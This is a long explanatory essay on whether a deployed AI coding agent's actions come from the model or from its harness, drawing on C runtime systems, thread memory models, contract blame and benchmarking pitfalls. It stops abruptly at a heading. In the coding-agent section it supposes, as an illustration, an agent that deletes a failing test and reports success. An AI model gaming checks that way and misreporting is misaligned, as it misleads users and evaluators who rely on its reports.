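# Model or harness: attributing what a deployed AI agent does

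## Programs, runtime systems and agent harnesses

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs to get a task done. The model is a trained neural network that can only take in text (sometimes images too) and return text. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, selects the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and determines when to stop. Coding agents and email assistants are both built this way. People tend to call the whole agent by the model's name, so when an agent deletes the wrong file or tops a ranking, they may credit or blame the model for something the harness did.

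Computer scientists faced a similar problem with programming languages decades ago. A running program does much that its author never wrote, and the part that supplies this behavior came to be called the runtime system. The distinction between program and runtime system comes with definitions, a rough test and a working procedure for deciding who has to fix what.

### What the program does and what the runtime supplies

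A programmer writes source code, which is text in a language such as C, Python or Java. A compiler translates that text into another language, usually the machine code of a particular processor. An interpreter executes the text, often after translating it first. Either way, other code has to help while the program runs. *Compilers & Interpreters* (2026), a University of Alaska Fairbanks course page, defines the runtime system as "code that assists in, or sometimes performs, execution of a program". In C++, for example, the words `new` and `delete` call runtime code that allocates and frees memory. The Python and Java runtimes also collect garbage, which means they automatically free memory the program no longer uses.

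A language's execution model determines what its runtime has to do. The model is the set of rules that state what each element of the language does and in what order. Someone who reads a C program and works out the result in their head is applying C's execution model: statements run one after another, and multiplication comes before addition. The compiler handles part of the execution model before the program runs and the runtime system handles the rest, so the two depend closely on each other. The compiler creates a run-time environment and generates code on the assumption that the program will run inside it, according to *Run-Time Environments*, a chapter of Pearson's textbook *Compilers: Principles, Techniques, and Tools*.

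One common definition of runtime behaviour is "any behavior not directly attributable to the program itself". *Runtime System* (Brandenburg, 2010), a set of university lecture slides, defines the runtime system more narrowly, as everything that is neither part of the operating system nor explicitly supplied by the user, whether in the program or in third-party libraries. Because both definitions work by exclusion, they only help someone who already knows what the program does, so a test that identifies runtime behaviour directly is useful.

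The usual test is invariance, meaning that a behaviour belongs to the runtime if it holds over every execution of every program. The usual example is the stack in C, a region of memory where each function call gets space for its local variables and gives it up on return. The stack has to be set up, but no line of the source code does this, and it happens in the same way whatever the program does. If one particular program calls a function named `square` on the number 4, that call comes from the program's text.

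The test is limited because the invariance holds only within one implementation of a language. Appel's *A Runtime System* (1990) describes a compiler for the language Standard ML that uses no runtime stack. Standard ML programs allocate memory so heavily that the compiler's builders prioritized fast allocation and garbage collection, and they dropped the stack to get them. The stack is therefore an implementer's choice, while the language itself fixes higher-level behavior. For example, ISO/IEC's *Programming languages — C* (2022), a working draft of the international standard for C, requires that variables that last for the whole run have their initial values before the program starts. The environment must then call a designated function, normally `main`, which returns 0 if it runs to its closing brace. The programmer writes none of this, and any conforming implementation for ordinary computers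 supplies it. Running many programs on one compiler separates the program's part from the rest, but a second compiler is needed to tell which of the remaining behavior the language requires and which one team chose.

### The split in a file

The division is also visible in the files that make up a program. A C program might have two source files, one that defines `square` and one whose `main` returns `square(4)`. A compiler can turn each into an object file, which holds machine code for the programmer's functions and gaps where the code refers to something defined elsewhere. A second tool, the linker, joins object files and fills the gaps. Given only these two object files, the standard Linux linker warns that it cannot find a symbol named `_start`, but it still produces a file, which crashes on launch.

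The missing symbol, `_start`, comes from the runtime. Oracle's Solaris manual page *crt1.o, crti.o, crtn.o, __start_crt_compiler* documents the object file that supplies it, `crt1.o`, which also prepares the process, calls `main` and finally calls `exit`. A compiler can supply a function for `crt1.o` to run immediately before `main`. If that function returns a nonzero value, the process ends without running `main`. Code that the programmer did not write, and may not know about, can therefore determine whether `main` runs.

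On a 64-bit Linux machine, the self-contained executable for this toy program is 851 KiB and contains 1,704 named symbols, including routines for sorting and memory allocation. Replacing the standard startup routine with a hand-written one of about five lines reduces the executable to 9.1 KiB and seven symbols. Both versions exit with status code 16.

The difference can't be neatly called "the runtime", because definitions of a runtime system use different criteria. For Appel, the runtime implements primitive features of the language, while the standard library is typically written in the language itself. *Run-time Systems* (2023), a set of University of Rochester course notes, defines a runtime system as a library that makes assumptions about how the compiler works. A garbage collector qualifies because it needs the compiler's help to find the program's pointers into memory, while a sorting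 routine that needs no such help is just a library. The definition by subtraction leaves unclear whether a sorting routine is part of the runtime, because it does not settle whether a routine's behaviour is "directly attributable" to its caller.

The object file also contains calls that the programmer didn't write. The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a free compiler, comes with a low-level runtime library. According to its documentation, GCC automatically inserts calls to this library whenever an operation is too complicated to write out in place. On some processors this includes integer division, and on others all floating-point arithmetic. A programmer who types a division sign may therefore get an object file that calls a library routine. There are often no clear criteria for the boundary between program and runtime system, but people who build compilers can work without them because they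 have a written specification.

### How a specification settles fault

When a program misbehaves, developers usually need to know who has to change something, rather than whether some routine counts as runtime. They can use the C standard to find out, because "shall" in ISO/IEC's conformance clause expresses "a requirement on an implementation or on a program". The implementation is the software that translates programs and supports their execution, so a compiler or its runtime can violate the standard, just as a program can.

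The standard also marks out the areas where it leaves matters open, and it gives each a name with an exact meaning.

| Term | What the standard requires | Example | Who answers for a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified behaviour | One of two or more permitted outcomes, with no rule on which | The order in which a function's arguments are evaluated | The program, if it relied on one outcome |
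| Implementation-defined behaviour | The same, but each implementation must document its choice | What happens to the top bit when a signed integer shifts right | The implementation, if it departs from its own documentation |
| Undefined behaviour | Nothing at all | Following a null pointer, one that points to no object | The program |

Everywhere else, an implementation has to reproduce the observable behaviour of an abstract machine, an imaginary computer that follows the standard's rules exactly. Observable behaviour consists of the contents of files when the program ends, the way input and output appear on interactive devices, and accesses to variables that the programmer has marked as `volatile`. The compiler may change anything else, for example by skipping a calculation whose result nothing uses. "Compiler bug" can therefore be defined precisely as a difference between a correct program's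 observable behaviour and what the abstract machine would have produced.

GCC's maintainers apply this every day. Their manual says that if the compiler produces valid assembly code that does not correctly execute the source, that is a compiler bug. It also warns about programs that have undefined behaviour but happened to work under another compiler. In the manual's example, the function call `f (*p++, *p++)` advances the same pointer twice. The other compiler may have handled the two steps as the programmer intended, and GCC may handle them differently. The manual says that neither compiler is wrong in such cases and that the bug is in the program.

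This case matters beyond C because the obvious experiment would mislead. Someone who holds the program fixed, changes the compiler and sees a different result will want to blame the new compiler. GCC's bug-reporting page has a clearer example. A short program fills an array of two 16-bit numbers with 1111, then overwrites both through a pointer of the wrong type. Compiled without optimisation, it prints "2222 2222". With optimisation, on some machines, it prints "1111 1111". The compiler's setting caused the difference, but the program is at fault, because C forbids access to a variable through a pointer of an incompatible type and the compiler may optimise on the assumption that programs obey this rule. The maintainers ask anyone with a complaint to recompile with certain optimisations switched off, and if that makes a difference, "your code is probably not correct".

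Swapping a component can show which change altered the behaviour, but determining whether the component broke a rule also requires a statement of the rules.

Sometimes the compiler is at fault. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing compilers with random programs from their generator, Csmith. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested both crashed and silently produced wrong code when given valid input. The input had to be valid because a failure on a program with undefined behaviour would not have shown that the compiler was at fault. In other cases nobody is at fault. The non-bug that GCC's users report most often is a rounding effect. Dividing 0.5 by 0.01 and dropping the fractional part gives 50 on some systems and 49 on others, because computers store most fractions only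 approximately.

Some programmers resent this arrangement. The newsgroup posting *Re: Undefined behaviour in C23* complains that compiler maintainers close bug reports as invalid whenever the code has undefined behaviour, even where earlier versions of the same compiler ran it as intended and a repair would be easy. The complaint has force, because the user sees an upgrade break a working program. But the quarrel is over whether the rule is sensible and who should bear the consequences. The posting does not dispute that the code has undefined behaviour, so the failure can still be attributed to the code under that rule.

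### The parts of an agent

An agent also has layers, and the terms for them are newer and less precise. In *Your Agent Is Not the Model*, the engineer Wright (2026) divides an agent into the model, the inference service that runs it, and the harness.

The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training. An inference engine, meaning serving software and the hardware it runs on, does all the computing. It splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for each possible next token. Then it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For the largest models, this happens in a data centre, behind a hosted service that also handles billing.

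The harness is ordinary software. *What is a Harness?* (2026), a post by Earendil, a company that makes harnesses, gives it four jobs. It sends the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, with every request. It describes tools to the model, such as a web search or a command line, and contains the code that runs them. It runs the loop in which the model's output leads to an action and the result goes back to the model. Most harnesses also have a translation layer that lets them work with models from different companies, sometimes several within a single task. Everything the harness sends has to fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take in in one call.

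The simplest formula for an agent is model plus harness. Earendil calls this formula simplistic, and its comparison of a trained-in document with a system prompt suggests one difficulty. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 to absorb a widely publicised "soul document", which describes what the model is and how it should act. A system prompt is more like the instructions a new employee receives on the first day. A rule such as "ask before deleting files" could be in the weights or in the system prompt, and a user watching the agent ask before each deletion could not tell which.

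Wright goes further and claims that people who say "my model is doing this or that" are usually describing what the harness orchestrates. That may well be right for much everyday talk, but Wright offers it as an observation from practice, without measurements.

### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a user opens a coding agent in the code folder of a small web shop and asks it to fix the failing discount test. A typical turn goes like this.

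1. The harness builds the model's input. It puts in the system prompt, the descriptions of its tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command) and the user's request. It may add project notes or a list of the files in the folder.
2. The inference engine converts the input to tokens and computes the model's output from the weights, one token at a time.
3. The model's output is a tool call, a short piece of structured text requesting that the harness run the discount test. Nothing has yet happened on the user's computer.
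4. The harness parses the call, checks it against any permission rules, runs the test and captures what the test printed. If the log is very long, the harness may cut it.
5. The harness adds the log to the earlier text and sends everything to the inference engine again. The model itself carries no memory from one call to the next, so whatever the harness leaves out is gone.
6. The model returns a call to read the file that computes discounts, and the harness supplies the contents. The model returns an edit that changes "more than 100 euros" to "100 euros or more", and the harness writes the edit to disk.
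7. The model returns a call to run the test again. The harness runs it, and it passes.
8. The model returns a closing message with no tool call in it. The harness treats the missing call as the end of the loop and shows the message to the user. It could also have stopped earlier, at a limit on the number of calls or on cost.

The model produced five pieces of text in this turn. Every change to the user's files came through the harness.

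Now suppose that the agent had deleted the failing test and reported success. The deletion began as text from the model, but the harness may still have been at fault. It may have cut the lines that named the faulty calculation when it shortened the log in step 4. The system prompt may have put heavy stress on leaving no test failing. Or the model may have requested a small edit to the test file, and the editing tool replaced the wrong passage. Wright ends with a table that matches symptoms to layers, on the principle that whoever can name the layer can fix it. The table names a single layer for some symptoms, such as the harness when the model lacks context. But it lists "Model or context supplied by harness" for bad reasoning and "Harness or model" for a malformed tool call, so those symptoms alone don't identify the layer at fault.

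A C programmer would check such a case against the C standard. The malformed tool call can be checked in a similar way, because the harness gives the model a format for each tool, and the raw text of the call either fits that format or does not. If it fits and the harness misread it, the harness is at fault. If it does not fit, the model is probably at fault, provided the harness described the format properly. The deleted test can't be checked this way, because no document specifies which texts a model may return for every input it might receive. A soul document describes the model's character and priorities, but it does not define behavior nearly as precisely as a language standard does.

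The invariance test is also less reliable for deployed agents. C's runtime sets up the stack in the same way while the programs it runs vary, and a harness can likewise send the same system prompt in every session. But in a deployed agent, only the task changes between sessions. The model's weights stay the same too, so a habit learned in training will appear as regularly as an effect of the system prompt.

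In C, runtime behaviour is whatever the program's text does not account for, and people who disagree about what that includes can consult a standard. Can "not attributable to the model itself" be defined as usably, so that an evaluator could take an agent's recorded action and identify the component responsible with a test that someone else could repeat?

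## Where the split fails in ordinary software: threads and speed tests

C has a written standard and maintainers with decades of practice in applying it, but the division between program and runtime system still fails in places. It failed for threads because two sets of rules applied and neither covered the gap between them. No rule covers speed, so the only way to find out what made a run fast or slow is to measure.

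### Calls that C does not explain

A thread is a single sequence of steps through a program. A program with two threads carries out two sequences at once, and both can read and write the same variables. The C standard did not mention threads until 2011, so C programmers got them from a library, typically POSIX threads (Pthreads).

The Pthreads call `pthread_mutex_lock(&m)` looks like a call to any other library routine, such as one that sorts a list. Someone who knows C can work out what a sorting routine does by reading its source code, but can't do the same for the lock. A lock makes every other thread that requests it wait until the current holder releases it, and the C of that time had no concept of another thread. The call brings in a second execution model, which the Pthreads library and the operating system implement together. The usual term is an API-invoked execution model, where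 an API (application programming interface) is the set of calls that a piece of software offers.

Someone who reads a threaded program using only C's rules can mispredict what it does. *Threads Cannot Be Implemented As a Library* (Boehm, 2005) gives an example in which all variables start at zero. One thread runs `x = 1; r1 = y;` while another runs `y = 1; r2 = x;`. On nearly all real systems, `r1` and `r2` can both end up as 0, even though a reader would expect at least one to be 1 because one of the assignments has to happen first. The compiler may swap the two statements within a thread because the swap doesn't affect that thread on its own, and the processor may reorder its reads and writes for the same reason.

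Pthreads dealt with this by requiring programmers to use locks so that no thread could read or change a "memory location" while another thread might be changing it. Compilers treated a lock call as a call to unknown code that might touch any global variable, so they did not move reads and writes across it. The lock routines contained instructions that stopped the processor from moving them across it too. Boehm agreed that this works most of the time.

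### A lost write that broke no clear rule

C lets programmers pack several small numbers into one machine word, as bit-fields. Boehm's example has a 17-bit field `a` and a 15-bit field `b` in a 32-bit word. Very few processors can write exactly 17 bits, so the compiler turns `a = 42` into several steps: copy the whole word, replace 17 bits of the copy, and write the whole word back. This also writes `b`, but in a program with one thread `b` just gets the value it already had. With a second thread, the steps can interleave like this:

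| Step | Thread 1 (`a = 42`) | Thread 2 (`b = 7`) | Word in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copies the word | | a = 0, b = 0 |
| 2 | | Copies the word, changes `b`, writes the word back | a = 0, b = 7 |
| 3 | Changes `a` in its old copy, writes the word back | | a = 42, b = 0 |

The 7 is gone, although no line of the program sets `b` back to 0.

It is hard to say whose fault this is. The compiler followed the C standard, which described only single-threaded programs. The lock routines worked as the Pthreads standard specified. The programmer used two threads to write to two different fields, which seems to follow the Pthreads rule. Whether it does depends on what counts as a "memory location", which the Pthreads standard did not define. When someone asked for clarification, the answer was that each implementation was meant to define the term. If an implementation counts the whole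 word as one location, the program is wrong, but if it counts each field separately, the compiler is wrong. A programmer could not tell from the two standards which was the case.

The problem affects ordinary variables as well as bit-fields, where it was already known. Boehm also considers eight one-byte fields, `a` through `h`, that fill a 64-bit word. The programmer protects `a` with one lock and the other seven with another. If the program sets `b` through `h` in sequence, a compiler could save time by reading `a`, combining it with the seven new values and writing all eight bytes at once. This would erase any change another thread made to `a` between the read and the write, even if that thread held the correct lock. On Boehm's reading, Pthreads allowed this even for unrelated global variables, and no interesting Pthreads program could be called portable.

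The rule is also circular. Suppose `x` and `y` are zero, one thread runs `if (x == 1) ++y;` and the other runs `if (y == 1) ++x;`. Neither condition is ever true, so neither thread writes and the program obeys the rule. But a compiler that only has to preserve single-threaded behaviour could make the first thread add 1 to `y` and then subtract it if `x` is not 1, and make the same change to the other thread with `x` and `y` swapped. Now both threads write, and the program breaks the rule. Whether the program is at fault depends on what the compiler did to it, and whether the compiler was allowed to do that depends on whether the program was at fault. Boehm thought this transformation far-fetched, but the definition does not settle whether it is allowed.

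Boehm had run into an intermittent failure caused by another optimisation, in which the compiler keeps a shared variable in a processor register during a loop and copies it back to memory around each lock call. This adds reads and writes when the thread does not hold the lock. At least four compilers, three of them production compilers, had done this. Boehm judged that the resulting code was "completely broken" even though it met the letter of the Pthreads standard.

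On a mailing list for the programming language Erlang, Michael Williams objected that anyone who wrote programs like Boehm's examples would need their head examined. Sagonas (2005), in *Erlang (mild) PL buzz*, replied that this missed the point, because a compiler can reasonably create such situations by transforming code that looked harmless.

Bugs found in Linux supported Sagonas. By 2012, Linux developers had found a corrupted lock in btrfs, a file system. The lock sat next to a bit-field, and on Itanium processors GCC updated the bit-field by rewriting 64 bits, which included the lock. On ordinary 64-bit PCs, GCC changed only 8 bits, and the same code worked. The developer Jan Kara raised this with GCC's maintainers, who replied that C gave no guarantee against it. They added that the new C++ memory model would, but that GCC had not implemented it yet. Walters (2012) quotes this reply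 in *Memory corruption due to word sharing* and suggests protecting each bit-field with a single lock. But according to another message in the thread, the kernel already did that, and the damage was to the separate word beside the bit-field. In 2013 the same fault appeared in Linux's networking code, and Herrenschmidt (2013), in *af_unix*, thought it nearly impossible to fix every other lock at risk.

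A swap test, in which one component changes while the other stays fixed, would have been little help here. The corruption disappears when btrfs moves from Itanium to a PC, so a developer can infer that the processor and the code generated for it matter, but not whether the kernel or GCC should be changed.

### How the 2011 standards assigned the fault

The 2011 C++ and C standards added threads to the languages. Boehm and Adve's *Foundations of the C++ Concurrency Memory Model* describes the design for C++, which the C committee was also discussing at the time. The design starts from executions in which the steps of all threads happen one at a time, in some interleaved order. Two operations from different threads conflict if they access the same memory location and at least one of them writes to it. A program has a data race if two conflicting operations can occur one directly after the other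 in such an order and at least one is an ordinary read or write rather than a synchronising one. A program with a data race has undefined behaviour, as does one that follows a null pointer. Any other program must behave as if its steps had happened in one of those interleaved orders.

This removes the circularity, because the test for a race applies to the program as written. In the example with `x` and `y`, no interleaved order makes either condition true, so the program has no race. A compiler that adds a visible write is therefore at fault.

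The committees also had to define "memory location". WG21's *Data races and common initial sequence* (2014), an entry in the C++ committee's list of issues, quotes the definition of a location as either one object of a basic type, such as a number or character, or an unbroken run of bit-fields. Threads can update different locations without interfering with each other. The definition settles the disputed cases as follows.

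| What two threads write at the same time, without a common lock | Before 2011 | Under the 2011 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Two adjacent bit-fields | Depends on the implementation | The program is at fault |
| Two one-byte fields in the same word | Depends on the implementation | The compiler is at fault if a write is lost |
| A bit-field and an ordinary variable beside it | Depends on the implementation | The compiler is at fault if a write is lost |

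So Boehm's original bit-field program is still unsafe under the new standards, which treat the error as the programmer's. The programmer can fix it by using one lock for both fields, or by putting a zero-length bit-field between them, which splits them into separate locations. The coding rules of SEI, a software institute at Carnegie Mellon University, now state that the one-byte fields need no lock.

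The committees drew the line there for practical reasons. Boehm (2008), in *Rationale for the C++ working paper definition of "memory location"*, explains that little hardware can update individual bits independently and efficiently, while all mainstream machines can write single bytes. In experiments at HP, protecting the neighbours of bit-fields changed running times by well under 1%, which was within measurement noise. Some members of the C committee were still uneasy because the definition rules out certain optimisations. For example, a loop might replace every nonzero element of an array with its reciprocal. Some processors can handle many elements at once, but only if they write all of them, including the zeros that the program leaves alone. The new rule forbids the compiler from adding those writes. Boehm accepted the loss of speed and argued that a looser rule would make C++ "essentially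 unusable for multithreaded programming".

In 2005, there was no fact about who was at fault. The committees later decided who would be at fault from then on, partly by considering who could avoid the problem more easily. Their text still left gaps. In 2014, WG21 received a question about how the definition fits with another rule on shared data, and it accepted a resolution in November 2024.

### Contracts and blame

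Language standards are slow to write and cover whole languages. Programmers can also write rules, called contracts, for the boundary between a single function and the code that calls it, and software can check these rules while the program runs. Hinze, Jeuring and Löh give the example of `head`, which returns the first element of a list. Its contract requires a non-empty list. If some code calls `head` with an empty list, that code is to blame, and the error message should point to the call.

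*Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) starts with a similar case. A function `f` accepts whole numbers greater than 9 and returns whole numbers from 0 to 99. The contract system checks the input and the output. The caller is to blame for an input of 5, and `f` is to blame if it returns 200 for an input of 10.

Assigning blame gets harder when functions are passed as inputs to other functions. Suppose `g` takes a function like `f` as input. Under `g`'s contract, `g` may give that function only numbers above 9, and the function must return numbers from 0 to 99. The system can't check this when the caller hands over `f`, because no algorithm can determine in general how a function will behave on every input, so it has to wait until `g` uses `f`. If `g` then calls `f` with 0, `g` is to blame, even though `g` is the one that was called. If `g` calls `f` with 10 and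 gets −10, `g`'s caller is to blame for supplying a function that violated the contract.

Findler and Felleisen turn this into a rule that a machine can apply. Written with arrows, `g`'s contract is (above 9 → 0 to 99) → 0 to 99. Under the rule, `g` is responsible for each condition that stands to the left of an even number of arrows, and the caller is responsible for the rest. "Above 9" stands to the left of both arrows, so `g` is responsible for it. The "0 to 99" inside the brackets stands to the left of only the outer arrow, so the caller is responsible. The last "0 to 99" stands to the left of none, and zero is even, so `g` is responsible. In each case, the responsible party is the one that supplied the bad value.

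The failure may show up long after the mistake. In DrScheme, a programming environment, plug-ins supply functions that build panels for the preferences window, and DrScheme runs those functions only when a user opens that window. The contract system therefore has to record where each contract came into force and report that place along with where the check failed.

A contract can also be wrong. *Correct Blame for Contracts* (Dimoulas, Findler and colleagues, 2011) examines contracts whose check on the result uses the input, and shows that one established method sometimes blamed an innocent module. In one example, the client supplies a function that returns its input unchanged, under a contract that says the function takes and returns positive numbers. The server calls it with 42 and gets 42, so both sides have met the contract's terms. But the contract's own check on the result calls the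 function with 0, which is not positive. A method called "lax" misses this. The established method, "picky", detects it and blames the server. In another example with the same flaw, "picky" blames the client.

Dimoulas and colleagues proposed a third method, "indy", which treats the contract as a separate party that can itself be at fault. Under their condition for correct blame, a system may blame a party only if that party controls the flow of values into the check that failed. They proved that indy meets this condition and showed that picky doesn't. Picky and indy raise an error on exactly the same programs, so a check can reliably detect that something went wrong and still blame the wrong party. Similarly, when an automatic test marks an AI agent's work as a failure, the mistake may be in the test itself.

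Blame also depends on whose code the contract counts as. In Racket, the successor to the language DrScheme was built for, a module can attach contracts to the functions it exports, and Racket treats those contracts as part of that module. In the example above, this convention puts the blame back on the server. That is defensible, since the server's programmer wrote the faulty check, but it is a convention about ownership.

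Blame that is correct in this sense may not lead to the bug. The caller that passed an empty list to `head` may have received it from another function that has no contract. *Does blame shifting work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) questioned the assumption in the literature that blame narrows down the code a programmer has to search.

These methods also work only if somebody has written a contract at the relevant boundary, and even then the contract usually covers only part of what the function should do. A contract for a square-root function might require only that the result is not negative, so a function that returned 7 for every input would satisfy it.

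### Speed, which no contract covers

The C standard doesn't specify how fast a program must run. If a program runs slowly, nobody has broken a rule, so the only way to find the cause is to experiment. The swap test seems well suited to this, because an experimenter can change one component, keep everything else the same and compare the times.

Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009), in *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!*, showed how such an experiment can mislead. They tested whether GCC's highest standard optimisation level, O3, makes programs faster than the level below it, O2. For each of twelve C programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of speed tests, they divided the running time under O2 by the running time under O3. A result above 1 means that O3 made the program faster.

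They then varied two things that should not matter. One was the size of the environment variables, short pieces of text, such as a user's name, that the operating system gives every program at launch. They lengthened a dummy variable, which the programs never used, by 63 bytes at a time up to about 4,000 bytes. The other was the order in which the linker joined the object files: they tried the default order, alphabetical order and 31 random ones. At each setting they ran each program five times with O2 and five times with O3.

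The result ranged from 0.91 to 1.07 for the program perlbench and from 0.88 to 1.09 for lbm, depending on the size of the unused variable. Two researchers could both have measured lbm correctly, with one reporting that O3 slows it down by 12% and the other that O3 speeds it up by 9%. On the main test machine, which had an Intel Core 2 processor, the size of the environment determined whether O3 appeared to help or harm four of the twelve programs, and link order did the same for five.

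Repeating the runs would not have revealed the problem, because the five runs at each setting agreed closely and so gave each wrong answer a narrow margin of error. Changing the compiler did not remove the problem either. The team had expected Intel's own compiler to do better on Intel's processors, but with that compiler the size of the environment changed the verdict for six programs instead of four.

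The cause is memory layout. The operating system places the environment variables in memory before the stack, so a longer variable moves the stack and changes where every local variable sits relative to the blocks in which the processor handles memory. Mytkowicz and colleagues confirmed this by forcing the stack to start at the same address regardless of the environment's size. The effect then disappeared for every program except perlbench, which copies the environment into another area of memory when it starts. When they fixed the position of that area too, most of the remaining effect disappeared. They could not fully explain the rest, partly because Intel does not publish enough detail about its processors.

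The typical effect was much smaller than these extremes. Changing the size of the environment moved the median program's result by 0.01 on the Core 2 and by 0.04 on an older Pentium 4. For link order, the figures were 0.02 and 0.08. Mytkowicz and colleagues also surveyed 133 conference papers, where the median reported speed-up was 10%, and argued that setup effects could easily hide a gain of that size. That is true for perlbench and lbm, but for the median program a 10% gain would usually still show. A researcher who tests in a single setup can't tell which kind of program they have, however, and none of the surveyed papers dealt with the problem adequately.

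Most of those papers used several test programs so that the errors might cancel out. To check this, the team averaged over all its programs in each of 66 setups, and the average still varied by 7%.

Their main remedy is to randomise the setup. For perlbench, they combined 22 link orders with 22 environment sizes to get 484 setups, and ran the program three times in each at both O2 and O3. They then compared the O2 and O3 running times with a t-test, a standard test for a difference between averages. The speed-up was 1.007, give or take 0.003, so O3 makes perlbench about 0.7% faster. Results from single setups had ranged from a 9% loss to a 7% gain.

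The average is a fair measure of whether O3 helps in general. It does not predict O3's effect on a particular machine and environment, because the benefit depends on how the optimised code is laid out in memory. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that part of the result comes from the combination of optimisation and layout rather than from either alone. Comparisons of AI models that use only one harness can have the same problem.

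Randomising also takes many runs. The perlbench figure needed 2,904, which is manageable for a program that finishes in about five seconds. Randomising also covers only the factors the experimenter thinks to vary. Mytkowicz and colleagues mention room temperature, which affects a processor's clock speed. If all the O2 runs had taken place on a cool morning and all the O3 runs on a hot afternoon, randomising across 484 memory layouts would not have corrected for the difference in temperature.

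## Which part of an agent is the program

We can separate what a program does from what its runtime supplies only after deciding which part is the program. In C, the program is the text the programmer wrote. A coding agent has at least four parts that could be called the program, and each choice has had supporters.

OpenAI's Codex CLI is a good test case because its harness is open source and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works. Codex builds a request mainly from instructions, a list of tools and a list of messages. It sends this to the Responses API, a hosted service that arranges the parts into a prompt and runs the model on it. The rest of the turn follows the same loop as in the web-shop example.

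The division works well in C because there is a specification, the runtime does the same thing in every execution, and a programmer can replace either the program or the compiler without changing what the other means. The table applies these three tests to four descriptions of Codex.

| Program | Runtime | Is there a specification? | Is the runtime the same in every execution? | Can either part be replaced? |
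|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inference engine | Yes, for the arithmetic | Largely | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Model | Harness | Only for the form of tool calls | No | Both still run, but behaviour changes |
| Harness | Model, called through an API | Only for the form of requests and replies | Yes, while the provider keeps the same version | Another model accepts the same requests but may respond differently |
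| Prompt | Model, as interpreter | No | Yes, while the provider keeps the same version | Another model accepts the same prompt but may respond differently |

### Weights as the program

In 2017 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in the essay *Software 2.0* that a neural network's weights are a kind of code that no human writes. Developers collect examples of the behaviour they want and choose the network's rough structure. Training then "compiles the dataset into the binary". On this view, the weights are like machine code, and the inference engine executes them.

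This is the closest match to C. A network's structure is in effect a formula that gives the probability of every possible next token for any weights and input. If an engine's results differ from the formula's by more than small rounding differences, the engine is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing what the model is for. The C standard likewise gives a program's text an exact meaning, whatever the programmer intended. The essay adds that networks consist mainly of two simple operations, multiplying matrices and replacing negative numbers with zero, which makes it easier to guarantee that an engine is correct. Today's language models use a few more operations, but the list is still short. Anyone who has the weights can run them on a different engine and compare the probabilities, but outsiders can't do this if the developer keeps the weights private.

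This mapping has two drawbacks. First, it has no separate place for the harness, since the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the test logs all count as input. It can be used to establish that the engine ran the model correctly, but not to decide whether the model or its instructions led the agent to delete a failing test. Second, the weights have an exact meaning, but nobody can read it. As the essay concedes, it is very hard to tell how a large network works, and developers usually repair one by adding training examples rather than by editing the faulty part.

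### The harness as the runtime

People who say that a harness "runs" a model treat the model as the program and the harness as its runtime. This is probably the most common view. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the harness as code that controls how the model is called. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the harness as an infrastructure layer and expect vendors to compete "at the runtime layer".

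Codex partly fits this reading. It runs the loop, starts processes and enforces permissions, much as a language's runtime manages memory. But the reading fails the invariance test, because the text Codex sends depends on the model, the user and the folder. By default, the instructions come from a file written for the particular model. Codex then adds a description of the current permissions, any instructions from the user or the project, and the name of its working folder. A project's instructions might include "never edit the tests", which directly affects the task.

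A defender of this reading could reply that only the loop is the runtime and the instructions are data it loads. This preserves the invariance, but then the instructions belong to neither the runtime nor the model, even though they are often what an evaluator wants to know about.

The model-specific instructions also interfere with swap tests, because someone who switches Codex to another model to see what changes will, by default, switch the instructions too. Bolin mentions the change of instructions only because it slows the service down. An evaluator who wants to compare models should use the Codex setting that names a fixed instructions file. Even then, the model and the harness are not independent, since controlled swaps show one model scoring very differently in different harnesses.

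### The harness or the prompt as the program

The code suggests the reverse, that the harness is the program. Codex is a program in the ordinary sense, with source files that developers write, review and release. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) accordingly calls a harness a "stateful program". On this view, the call to the model resembles a Pthreads lock call, because the rules of the harness's programming language don't determine what it returns.

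A lock call at least has a specification, even if it is incomplete. The Responses API specifies the fields of a request and the format of a reply. It also ranks messages by role, so a developer's message should carry more weight than a user's. The ranking helps when two instructions conflict outright, but it doesn't determine what the model should return when someone asks it to fix the discount test.

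In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue that this gap holds back the whole field. They distinguish a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" has both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. Most requests to a language model have neither in any exact form, so developers struggle to debug, reuse or replace a component. Some services can now force a model's output into a required structure, but this mostly ensures correct syntax, and a correctly formatted tool call can still delete the wrong file.

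Karpathy later placed the program in the prompt, saying in his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* that "your prompts are now programs that program the LLM", and that people write these programs in English. The version of this idea that fits agents best is in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a commentary on a 2026 interview, which describes the model as an interpreter and everything in the context window as the program. Its example is installing OpenCode, a coding agent. Instead of running an installation script, the user pastes a block of text into another agent, which inspects the computer and works out the steps.

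Karpathy's notes for the 2025 talk, reproduced by Lifeboat, also compare language models to operating systems, as well as to utilities and chip factories. The operating system comparison is mostly about how the industry might develop, and it does not provide a way to attribute a behaviour to one part of an agent.

The 2017 and 2025 views are compatible. A model's weights can be both a program for the inference engine and an interpreter for the prompt, just as the standard Python interpreter is itself a C program. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning a drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, and receives the flight time between the European cities. English has no reference manual that a programmer could check, as they could with C, to decide whether the bug is in the prompt or in the interpreter.

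In an agent, the prompt also grows with every step, so a line in a test log becomes part of the "program" for the next call. When a conversation grows too long, Codex has the API service replace it with a shorter list of items. One of these is encrypted and stands in for the model's understanding of the earlier conversation, so even the harness's developers can't read the whole program.

### Who makes each decision

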